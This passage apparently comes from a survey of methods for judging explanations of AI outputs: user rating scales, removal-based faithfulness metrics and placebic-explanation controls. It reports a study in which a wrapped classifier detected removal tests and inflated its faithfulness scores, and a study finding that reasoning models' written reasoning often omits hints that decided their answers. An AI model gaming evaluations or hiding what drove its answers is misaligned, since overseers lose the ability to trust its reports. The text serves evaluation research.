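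Participants rated accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction separately, but a single underlying factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in their answers. They apparently based all five ratings on one overall impression, a problem that a bigger panel would not have solved. Trained judges with written definitions may distinguish the qualities better, and researchers can check this by measuring how strongly the ratings of different qualities correlate. Automated metrics, such as the number of features a counterfactual changes, could not replace the panel because they generally correlated weakly with its ratings. However, with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, only strong correlations could be detected.

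### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Participants rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Six repeat the checklist: the explanation helps them understand, is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, shows them how to use the tool, and shows them how accurate it is. One new statement is that the explanation is useful to their goals, and the last is that it lets them judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

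The 2023 version omits the last statement, so totals run from 8 to 40 on the 2018 scale and from 7 to 35 on the 2023 scale. Only averages per statement are roughly comparable. The omitted statement is also the one closest to appropriate trust, so if a study includes it and then correlates satisfaction with trust, part of the correlation comes from that overlap.

Studies do not always make clear which scale they used. The *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* prints the seven statements from 2023 with seven-point answers, but credits them to a different framework. Kim and colleagues' review of 73 papers, *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found that 19 used an evaluation framework shared with another paper in the sample, and four of those 19 used the satisfaction scale. The other 54 used their own questions or adapted them from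 a study that appeared only once.

Designers can use satisfaction ratings to learn which presentation users prefer. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) showed 1,252 people an AI system's assessment of their well-being, either alone or with one of five kinds of explanation. Visual, interactive, textual and numerical explanations raised satisfaction by 0.78 to 0.92 points, while a comparison with the rest of the population raised it by only 0.22.

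But a satisfied user may still be mistaken about the system, as the 2023 paper acknowledges, and in some experiments users were as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones. Researchers therefore cannot use a rise in satisfaction as a substitute for a rating of goodness.

### The evidence behind the satisfaction scale

The 2018 paper reports three tests of the scale, and each is weaker than a reader who sees only the word "validated" might assume.

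For the first, 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The authors summarised the answers with a content validity ratio, which they attributed to the psychologist C. H. Lawshe. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, print Lawshe's formula:

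content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who chose "essential". Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" answers as well. Suppose 15 of the 35 experts call a statement essential, 15 call it useful and 5 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio is (15 − 17.5) / 17.5 = −0.14, so the statement fails. If the useful answers are included, the ratio is (30 − 17.5) / 17.5 = +0.71, and the statement passes.

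The recommended minimum ratio was 0.50. Even on the generous count, the average was 0.43 among participants with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists. The authors interpreted these results as reasonably high agreement. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many participants found it confusing.

The authors report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic is high when people who score one statement highly also score the others highly, which would happen even if all the statements measured general goodwill towards the tool. The authors do not state whose answers they used, but they report the figure among the results from the 35 experts, who were rating the statements and not any explanation. They also give an average correlation between statements of 0.71, which would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95 for eight statements. An alpha of 0.86 corresponds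 to an average correlation of about 0.43, so one of the two reported numbers is probably wrong.

In the third test, eight students and junior researchers at the authors' institute rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts had written the good versions. The authors wrote the bad ones, making them sparse and adding irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with p below .08.

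The printed test statistic does not fit that result. The paper gives F(1,6) = .455, which corresponds to a p of about .5. If four people rated the good versions and four the bad, the printed averages and standard deviations give F = 4.55 and p = .077, so the decimal point is most likely misplaced. The average of 42.75 is a more serious discrepancy, because eight statements with a maximum of 5 each cannot add up to more than 40. That average would be possible with nine statements, so the volunteers may have used the draft that still contained the confusing statement.

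Eight people are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to about 3 standard deviations. The bad versions had several faults at once, so the test can't show which fault people noticed. The scale is meant for people who have just worked with an AI system, but the volunteers only read about familiar technology.

The result is encouraging as a pilot. The 2023 paper adds no figures and describes the authors' own evaluations as small-scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found an alpha of 0.746 for eight statements, which is adequate but again shows only that the answers are correlated.

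### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed a ten-statement questionnaire for users, modelled on the System Usability Scale, which has been used for software since 1986. They use "causability" to mean how well an explanation gives a particular user a causal understanding of an output. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum divided by 50.

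In one example, a doctor rated a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. The ratings added up to 43 out of a possible 50, so the score was 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.20, from ten ratings of 1, and a user who is neutral on everything gives 0.60, so the scale does not start at zero as a percentage would.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average response on the causability scale. That benchmark appears to come from the usability scale, where 68 out of 100 is average, but the usability scale starts at zero and the causability scale does not. A usability score of 68 corresponds to an average rating of 3.72 per statement, after reversing the negatively worded ones, and the same average gives 0.74 on the causability scale. A system that scores 0.70 would be above the paper's benchmark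 but below the converted one. Neither benchmark is based on how explanations usually score, which would take data from many systems to establish.

*Measures for explainable AI* points out that the scale combines goodness with satisfaction. The statement about whether the explanations contradict one another concerns their quality, while the response to the one about needing help to understand them depends partly on the user. Other statements concern the interface, such as whether users could change the level of detail and whether explanations arrived promptly. If a designer removed a detail slider and the rating for changing the level of detail fell from 5 to 1, the score would drop by 0.08 even though the explanations were the same.

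Agreement with any of the ten statements also counts as favourable, whereas the usability scale mixes positive and negative statements. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will therefore raise the score.

Attanasio and Mortezapour translated the scale into Italian, asked 15 experts which statements were necessary, and applied Lawshe's formula to the answers, as he intended. They removed the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, which had a content validity ratio of only 0.08. That statement requires users to guess about other people. The Italian score is the sum of nine ratings divided by 45, and they advise caution because nobody has tested the scale's stability over time.

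### Newer questionnaires

In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) built a scale for rating whole sessions in which a user gets several explanations, for example by questioning a chatbot. They collected 40 statements, 33 of them from the older questionnaires, and cut them to 18 with the help of 13 experts. Then 238 people tried a course adviser or a welfare-application assistant, in either a well-designed or a deliberately poor version, and rated the experience.

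The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. When 35 participants repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their scores were fairly stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect consistency). This is a far more substantial test than the one with eight volunteers.

But the reported effect size of 1.76 standard deviations looks too large. With groups that far apart, a simple cut-off should assign about 81% of participants to the correct version, but the authors' classifier correctly assigned 63%. Their t-test also implies a difference of only about 0.8 standard deviations, which would still be a large effect.

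The scale's statements describe the user's experience, including whether it helped the user build trust in the AI system. Researchers who want to know whether better explanations change trust should leave that statement out of their measure of quality.

Three other instruments have narrower purposes. Vilone and Longo's 12-item questionnaire (2023) covers users' views of explanations, including whether they needed outside help to understand them. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) measures how users perceive explanations written by a language model, on dimensions such as comprehensibility and causability. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) ask whether people understand a model's inputs before the model is built. In their example, a loan refusal cites the applicant's "income",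 which people understand, and "character", which could mean many things. They tested their statements on 1,440 participants, and the results can help designers avoid explanations built on features that users don't understand.

| Instrument | Who answers | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Goodness Checklist | Independent judges, before the study | The explanation |
| *KEA Explain* rating guide | Whoever the researcher appoints as judge | The explanation |
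| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Users, after the task | The user's feeling of understanding |
| System Causability Scale | Users, after the task | A mixture of explanation, interface and feeling |
| XEQ Scale | Users, after a session | The user's experience, including trust |
| Vilone and Longo's questionnaire | Users | The user's view of the explanation |
| Business-process scale | Users | The user's view of the explanation |
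| Feature Understandability Scale | Intended users, before there is a model | The input features |

### Judging the template instead of single explanations

Software often generates explanations by filling in a template, which for the fraud tool might be "The receiving account is [age] old." Dodge and Burnett (2020) argue in *Position* that researchers should judge the template by generating thousands of explanations from it and examining the whole range.

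Their example comes from a system that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. Its explanation template gives the number of people in the training data who matched the offender and the share who reoffended. In one case the system predicted "likely to reoffend" but explained that 2 of 8 matching people, or 25%, had done so, which contradicts the prediction.

Dodge and Burnett filled in the template for an entire test set and plotted how often the matching cases agreed with each prediction. Many explanations were near 100% and looked convincing. Others were near 50%, which supports neither answer, and a few were close to zero, which contradicts the prediction being explained. These contradictions arose because the explanations drew on similar cases while the model made its predictions differently. Explanations near 50% need more evidence, but when one contradicts its prediction, someone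 needs to find out why the two methods disagree.

A user study could easily miss this. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants saw 14 decisions in a two-hour session. If 3% of a template's explanations refute themselves, a participant who sees 14 explanations has a 65% chance of seeing none that do, while a run of 1,000 explanations would contain about 30.

Dodge and Burnett then consider a deliberately bad repair. If 20 of 80 matching people reoffended, a new template could mention only those 20. No explanation would then contradict its prediction, but the template would conceal the other 60 people. A judge who read single explanations might well prefer this version, because noticing the fault requires comparing the template with the data behind it. Dodge and Burnett expect most people to agree that the change makes the explanations worse, but concede that no existing measure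 can determine by how much. Their argument for templates therefore also supports developing better measures of goodness.

Explanations written freely by a language model have no template for judges to check. The nearest equivalent is to run the same instructions on several hundred inputs and have judges look for recurring faults.

### Whether anyone can judge goodness out of context

Hoffman and colleagues raise an objection to their own checklist. They write that being an explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, because whether a statement explains something depends on what the user knows, needs and wants to do. Yet they also ask judges to assess explanations out of context. Dodge and Burnett imagine a scientist who explains quantum computing to another scientist and then, in the same words, to a child. They consider what the child hears a high-quality explanation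 given to the wrong audience. Someone who accepts the objection would reply that the explanation is good for the scientist and bad for the child, and has no quality independent of its audience.

Researchers running a user study should give the judges the context in which the explanation will be used. The instructions might describe a fraud reviewer who has one minute to block or release a transfer and knows nothing else about the customer. The instructions should also state the question the explanation has to answer. Hoffman and colleagues list several questions that users ask, including what the system just did, why it did not do something else, and how to avoid its failures. "The receiving account is one day old" could answer the first question but not the other two.

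Judgments made this way do not depend on whether the participants liked the explanation, but they apply only to the user and purpose described. If the bank decided to show the same reasons to customers, it would need new ratings.

Researchers can also use shared instructions to test the objection. The engineers and psychologists who disagreed about the greenhouse controller may have been imagining different users. If agreement rises once judges imagine the same user, differences in context explain part of the disagreement. If trained judges with the same instructions still can't agree on a statement, the researchers have no usable measure of that quality and should drop the statement.

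Defining a good explanation as one that has good effects on its users, as some people would, makes it impossible to ask whether good explanations cause those effects, since the answer would be yes by definition. If the effect were a rise in trust, the explanations that Sadeghi and colleagues attached to random answers would count as good.

The objection still applies where people disagree about an explanation's purpose. "2 of 8 matching people reoffended" is a bad justification for predicting that someone will reoffend, but if the figures are correct, it may be the most useful sentence on the screen for an official who wants to know when to overrule the system. Judges will rate it differently depending on which purpose they think it serves, so their instructions must specify whether an explanation should support the output or help users find its mistakes.

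## Testing whether an explanation is true to the system

Judges' ratings can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because judges see the explanation but not the computation that produced the output.

### What a judge cannot see

The fraud tool might have used the receiving account's age, which is a sound reason to flag a transfer, or the time of day, which is a weak one. The explanation might cite either.

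| What the tool used | What the explanation cites | How it looks to a judge | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Account age | Sensible | Yes |
| Time of day | Account age | Sensible | No |
| Time of day | Time of day | Odd | Yes |
| Account age | Time of day | Odd | No |

A judge who finds the reason odd can't tell whether the tool or the explanation is at fault. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) describe the same four combinations for heat maps on a picture of a bird. They warn that a judge who relies on how an explanation looks may lose trust in a model that works or, worse, gain trust in one that doesn't.

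Measures of plausibility and faithfulness can also rank explanation methods differently. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven collections of texts, such as film reviews, in which people had marked the words or passages that supported the right answer. It then compared ways of finding the words that mattered to a model, including LIME and attention, the weights that a language model gives to words while processing them. Attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven collections, but LIME scored higher on all seven in a test of how much the model depended on the chosen words. A panel of judges might well have preferred attention, even though it was less faithful.

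Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, conclude that user studies suit the presentation of an explanation, while the software that generates its content needs mainly algorithmic checks. They make an exception for models that people can read directly, such as a scorecard that adds up points, because the scorecard is its own explanation. The exception would not apply if the bank showed reviewers a language model's summary of the scorecard, since the summary could be wrong.

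### Removing the cited features

If the tool really relied on the account's age, hiding the age should change its fraud score. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two measures:

comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score without the cited features

sufficiency = score on the full input − score with only the cited features

Suppose the tool gives a transfer a fraud score of 0.90 and lists the account's age as the reason. If the score falls to 0.30 when the age is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.60, which supports the stated reason. If it falls only to 0.85, comprehensiveness is 0.05, and the flag was apparently based on other information. A negative value would mean that the score rose when the age was removed.

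Sufficiency instead measures how much the score falls when the tool is given only the cited feature. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80 when the tool is given only the account's age, sufficiency is 0.10. A low value is good because it means the cited feature accounts for most of the score. Some papers reverse the sign to make higher values better, so readers need to check the formula before comparing two studies.

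Neither number means much without a comparison. An explanation that cites half the input will usually have high comprehensiveness, because removing half the input would change most models' predictions. DeYoung and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and ran the same test on randomly chosen words. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words, so a method that scored 0.06 would have done no better than chance.

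A true explanation can also score low on a removal test. Suppose the tool's data show that the receiving account is one day old and that the customer has never paid it before, and either fact is enough for a flag. Removing only the account's age then leaves the tool's score at 0.85, even though the tool used it. Dembinsky and colleagues list this redundancy among the reasons removal tests can mislead. Researchers can check for it by removing related features together. If the tool's score falls sharply only when both facts are removed, the explanation was true but incomplete.

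### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Removing a feature usually means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can change the test's result. If engineers replace the account's age with zero, the tool treats the account as brand new, which is even more suspicious. The score stays at 0.90, so a faithful explanation fails the test. If they use the typical age of a receiving account, say 900 days, the score might fall to 0.30. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods on such tests depends heavily on the replacement.

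A blank isn't neutral either if the training data contained no blanks. Researchers call inputs that are unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A common objection is that the score may then fall because the input is strange, whether or not the missing feature was important.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for one trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall. In their view, the problem is that the model learned nothing about blanks from its data, so its response to them depends on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start its training. They give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Hiding the word leaves only a blank, which never appeared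 in training, yet every importance score depends on how the model responds to it. The explanation therefore partly reflects chance, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

Someone who wants a good score can exploit the same weakness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detected when a test had removed words. The program returned the classifier's usual answer for ordinary reviews. When the cited words were missing, it reported almost no confidence in that answer, as would happen if the explanation were perfectly faithful. Comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews had not changed. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that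 LIME scored without the added program.

The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence when the developer had a reason to optimise for it. A bank buying a fraud tool should therefore run the test itself, with replacement values that the vendor did not choose. The experiment doesn't show that honest scores are worthless, because an ordinary model has no such wrapper.

Researchers have proposed several repairs.

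- Retraining. Researchers remove the most important features from the training data, train a new model and measure how much worse it performs. The new model has seen inputs of this kind, but it isn't the one that needed explaining. The method also judges a large set of explanations at once, so it can't show whether the reason beside one particular flag was true.
- Training with gaps. Hase and colleagues gave the model a second copy of each training example with most of the words removed at random, which made gaps familiar. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. Researchers can then test single explanations of the model that people will actually use, provided that its developers trained it this way from the start.
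- A separate evaluator. A second model, trained on incomplete inputs, tries to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues defeated this check with explanations that merely encoded the answer. An explanation could consist of a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, for instance.
- Correcting for lost information. Explanation methods differ in how much of the input survives a removal test. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts the scores for the expected loss, so that a method doesn't do badly just because the test deleted more text.

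For a tool already in use, the practical approach is to replace features with realistic values, such as those from a randomly chosen legitimate transfer, and then repeat the test with a second kind of replacement. If the two kinds of replacement lead to different verdicts on an explanation, the study should report that the test was inconclusive.

### Changing a factor behind a written reason

Removal tests need a list of cited features, which free-text explanations don't provide. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends comprehensiveness and sufficiency to written explanations of models that answer questions about images. A more direct test is to change one factor in the input and check both the answer and the explanation. Suppose the bank suspects that a language model is flagging transfers because of the time of day.

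1. Take 200 flagged transfers made at 3 a.m.
2. Run each one again with the time changed to 3 p.m. and everything else the same.
3. Count the transfers that are no longer flagged. Suppose there are 50.
4. Check how many of the original explanations for those 50 mention the time. Suppose 10 do.

The explanations mentioned the time of the transfer in 20% of the cases where it decided the answer. This calculation excludes the other 150 transfers because changing the time did not change their results. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the bank should rerun some unchanged transfers to see how many flags disappear by chance.

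An explanation that listed every fact about the transfer would score 100% on this test. A good explanation should therefore mention the time more often when it matters than when it doesn't. The test also covers only the factors someone thought to change. If the tool reacts to the customer's surname, changing the time won't reveal that.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this logic to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced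 both, and the hints were artificial, so these percentages are no substitute for testing another system. But they show that fluent, detailed reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

Every sentence in such an explanation may still be true. The tool may have used both the account's age, which the explanation mentions, and the time of day, which the explanation omits. Whether this omission makes the explanation bad depends on which property the researcher wants to measure.

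### Twelve properties of an explanation

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation quality into twelve properties, known as Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". It also collects ways to measure each property without a user study, though some of these methods still need material that people have prepared.

| Property | Question | Can software measure it without people? |
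|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true to the model? | Yes |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Yes for outputs, but rarely for internal reasoning |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Yes |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Yes |
| Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this output from the alternatives? | Yes |
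| Covariate complexity | Are its features and their interactions easy to understand? | Partly. Some tests need concepts that people have defined. |
| Compactness | How short is it? | Yes |
| Composition | Is it well organised and presented? | Only in part, such as how realistic generated text looks |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate probabilities? | Yes, if it gives any |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Only through substitutes, such as the cost of following its advice |
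| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know or believe? | Partly. Experts must first supply the expected explanation. |
| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? | No. Someone has to give feedback. |

Nauta and colleagues insist on measuring correctness (faithfulness to the system) separately from coherence (plausibility). Many researchers had measured only one of them, or neither. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, a third offered only selected examples as evidence. Another 73 measured exactly one of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties, often coherence.

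Nauta and colleagues describe two further tests of correctness that don't remove anything from the input. One replaces the model's parameters with random numbers and checks whether the explanations change. If the fraud tool's explanations stay the same, they can't reflect what it learned. Some heat maps look so much like an outline of the objects in a picture that people would not notice this fault by looking at them. Passing the test proves little, because a wrong explanation may also change.

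The other test uses artificial data with a known rule. Researchers could invent transfers in which fraud depends only on the account's age, train a model on them, and check that the explanations cite the age. They first have to confirm that the model is almost always right, since otherwise it may not have learned the rule. Even then, the test shows only that the explanation method can work, and the method may still fail on the bank's real tool.

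### Choosing among metrics that disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications for their 2026 framework and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The framework classifies each group by the kind of explanation it suits, by how far it interferes with the model or data, and by which of seven qualities it measures:

- parsimony, or brevity
- plausibility
- coverage, meaning that every output gets an explanation
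- fidelity, their term for faithfulness
- continuity
- consistency
- efficiency, which includes computing time.

They left out controllability because measuring it requires users, and composition because it describes only the explanation's format. They also merged correctness with completeness because, in their view, an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or adds an irrelevant one.

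To choose a metric, a researcher first identifies the kind of explanation, then decides which qualities matter most for the purpose, and then compares the remaining metrics. The authors advise putting fidelity first when in doubt. They also recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those for random explanations, because few metrics have an agreed threshold for a good score.

If the fraud tool calculates how much each feature contributed and puts the largest contribution into a template, the framework treats the resulting sentence as a reworded feature explanation, even though it looks like a written one. The bank should therefore test the contributions and separately check that the template reports them correctly. There are 25 groups of metrics for feature explanations, while only two of the 41 groups are known to have been used with written explanations. The bank should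 also prefer metrics that work on the actual tool and its inputs, because tests that retrain or scramble the model are more useful for comparing explanation methods in general.

The most widely proposed group of metrics, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer. This comparison can measure faithfulness when the answer comes from an artificial rule, as in the invented transfers, but it mostly measures plausibility when the answer comes from people who marked what they thought was important. A study that reports "agreement with ground truth" therefore needs to state the source of that ground truth.

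Even metrics meant to measure faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose there are two explanations of the same fraud flag, and the model gives the full input a score of 0.90. Explanation A cites only the account's age. Explanation B cites the account's age, that this is a first payment, and the customer's ten years of honest banking, which counts against fraud.

| | Score without the cited features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only the cited features | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
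|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Explanation B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

B scores higher on comprehensiveness because it includes both reasons for suspicion, while A scores higher on sufficiency because it leaves out the evidence against suspicion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the ranking of explanations can reverse in this way between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. A researcher's choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation scores higher.

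*DocXEval* (2026) examined how often this matters in practice, using models that read documents containing text and images. It ranked explanation methods on several faithfulness metrics and measured how well the rankings agreed. One metric correlated moderately with most of the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two had no correlation with any of the rest and also failed to distinguish reliably between the explanation methods.

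When metrics disagree because they measure different things, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, a study can report both and explain why they differ. But a metric that can't separate good methods from bad ones on any dataset is probably noise, and averaging it with the others would only make the result worse. Some metrics also favour a method by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check on whether the features' contributions add up to the change in the model's output. Methods built to guarantee this always pass, so their perfect scores provide no new evidence.

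### Quality scores for explanations of images

Quality scores could also help users directly by warning them about bad explanations. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believing without Seeing* with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Like blind users of such a model, participants could not see the picture, so they had to rely on the answer and its explanation.

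The researchers gave each explanation two scores. Visual fidelity is the share of its details that are really in the picture. One language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and another model looks at the picture and answers them. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

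In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph was taken at noon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it, and described shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its highest point. Half of these details passed the check, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, so contrastiveness was 0.57.

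In the main experiment, each group of 30 people judged answers to 100 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. Each person judged ten answers, which gave 300 judgments per group. One group saw only explanations. Another also saw the product of the two scores, presented as the AI's confidence in the explanation. A third saw a random number presented the same way.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
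|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Explanation and random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Explanation and real score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The real score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, while the random score hardly changed it, so the content of the score mattered. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, but the random score alone accounted for 10 of those points. Seeing any number seems to have made people more cautious, and they also chose "unsure" more often when the number was random. Without the random-score group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of good scores.

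He and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that some participants saw the combined score described as visual fidelity or as contrastiveness. The results were much the same, so participants apparently used the score as a general sign of whether the answer was right, whatever it was supposed to measure.

That is also the quality for which the scores have the best evidence. On the questions used in the main part of the experiment, correct answers had clearly higher combined scores than wrong ones. On questions blind people had asked about their own photographs, GPT-4o's correct answers scored slightly lower than its wrong ones. The authors attribute this mainly to a faulty answer key. When an expert checked 20 "wrong" answers with high visual fidelity, 12 were valid, such as "downtown Toronto" where the key had only "tall buildings" and similar phrases. The explanation is reasonable, but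 the expert checked only answers that already had high scores, so we can't tell from this sample how the scores would perform with a corrected key.

Two experts also rated 100 explanations. Their agreement with the automatic scores, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 for visual fidelity and 0.4 for contrastiveness. The experts agreed with each other somewhat more, at 0.68 and 0.46. The scores are a rough substitute for expert ratings.

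Neither score measures faithfulness to the model. Visual fidelity compares the explanation with the picture, and the model could describe a clock accurately even if it chose its answer from the colour of the sky. In the main experiment, the model wrote its explanation after giving its answer, and the researchers did not test whether the stated details had influenced that answer. They could test this by hiding the clock in the picture and checking whether the answer changes.

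### What to report before recruiting anyone

Researchers can and should run all of these tests before the first participant arrives, because they can't repair a study afterwards if half its explanations turn out to be false.

- How the software produced the explanations, and whether the tests used the same version of the system that participants will see.
- How many explanations the researchers tested and how they drew the sample, with right and wrong outputs counted separately.
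- The formula for each metric, including which direction is good, how many features the test removed and what replaced them.
- The score of random explanations of the same length.
- The threshold for calling an explanation faithful, which the researchers should fix before they see the results.
- For written reasons, which factors they changed, how often the answer changed, and how often the explanation mentioned the factor when it did.
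- Any metrics that disagreed, including those that made the explanations look worse.
- Ratings of plausibility, kept apart from the faithfulness results.

Suppose the bank tests 200 explanations, 160 beside correct flags and 40 beside wrong ones. It counts an explanation as faithful if replacing the cited features lowers the fraud score by at least 0.20. Replacing randomly chosen features lowers the score that much in 12 of the 200 cases. Replacing the cited features does so in 150, so q, the share of good explanations, is 0.75 by this measure. The explanations pass in 130 of the 160 cases with correct flags (81%) but in only 20 of the 40 with wrong flags (50%). If the bank reported only the overall figure, readers could not tell that half the explanations fail beside wrong flags, where a reviewer most needs a true one.

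## Using empty explanations as a control

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence by giving one group of users placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but tell the user nothing new. They can then estimate the effect of presence by comparing this group with users who get no explanations, and the effect of content by comparing it with users who get real ones.

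### The copying-machine experiment

The word "placebic" comes from a field experiment that involved no AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a university library. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason added nothing to the request, since everyone who wants a copying machine has to make copies. The favour counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if the person had fewer.

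| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. The real reason seemed to help with the large favour, though the effect was not quite statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people habitually agree to any request that comes with a reason, and that they attend to the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. If that is right, empty explanations should have more effect on paid participants than on a bank's reviewers, who have more to lose.

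The evidence for this theory is weak. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the 33-point effect of the empty reason on small favours has a standard error of 14 points. With small and large favours combined, the effect is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The theory also requires the empty reason to work better for small favours than for large ones, and that difference is 33 points with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be due to chance. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

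Later results are mixed. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports three studies at copying machines, in which people complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Two of the studies also used the original requests, and neither reproduced the original result. Heino, Knittle and colleagues knew of only one published direct replication when they wrote *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (2018). An empty reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and a real reason by 0.69, but that replication excluded 34 of its 163 participants. Two looser replications found smaller effects.

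Even a successful replication would not show that people ignore the reasons they hear. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, reproduced the pattern of compliance but found that people had been paying attention. A person may notice that a reason is empty and still comply out of politeness. If placebic explanations raise trust in an AI system, that alone doesn't prove users failed to read them.

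Of the 25 people who heard the empty reason for a large favour, 19 refused. Retellings often leave out the large favours. For example, Language Log's *Generalization and truth* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation.

### Empty explanations in a nutrition app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI. They gave 30 people a mock-up of an app that recommends meals and asked them to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Salad was her least favorite food, but she would eat it if avoiding it affected the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

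Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account." The other ten were told what the app supposedly calculated from these details and how certain it was of its recommendation. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten participants in each of the other groups did. Both of those groups also gave higher median answers to most questions about trust.

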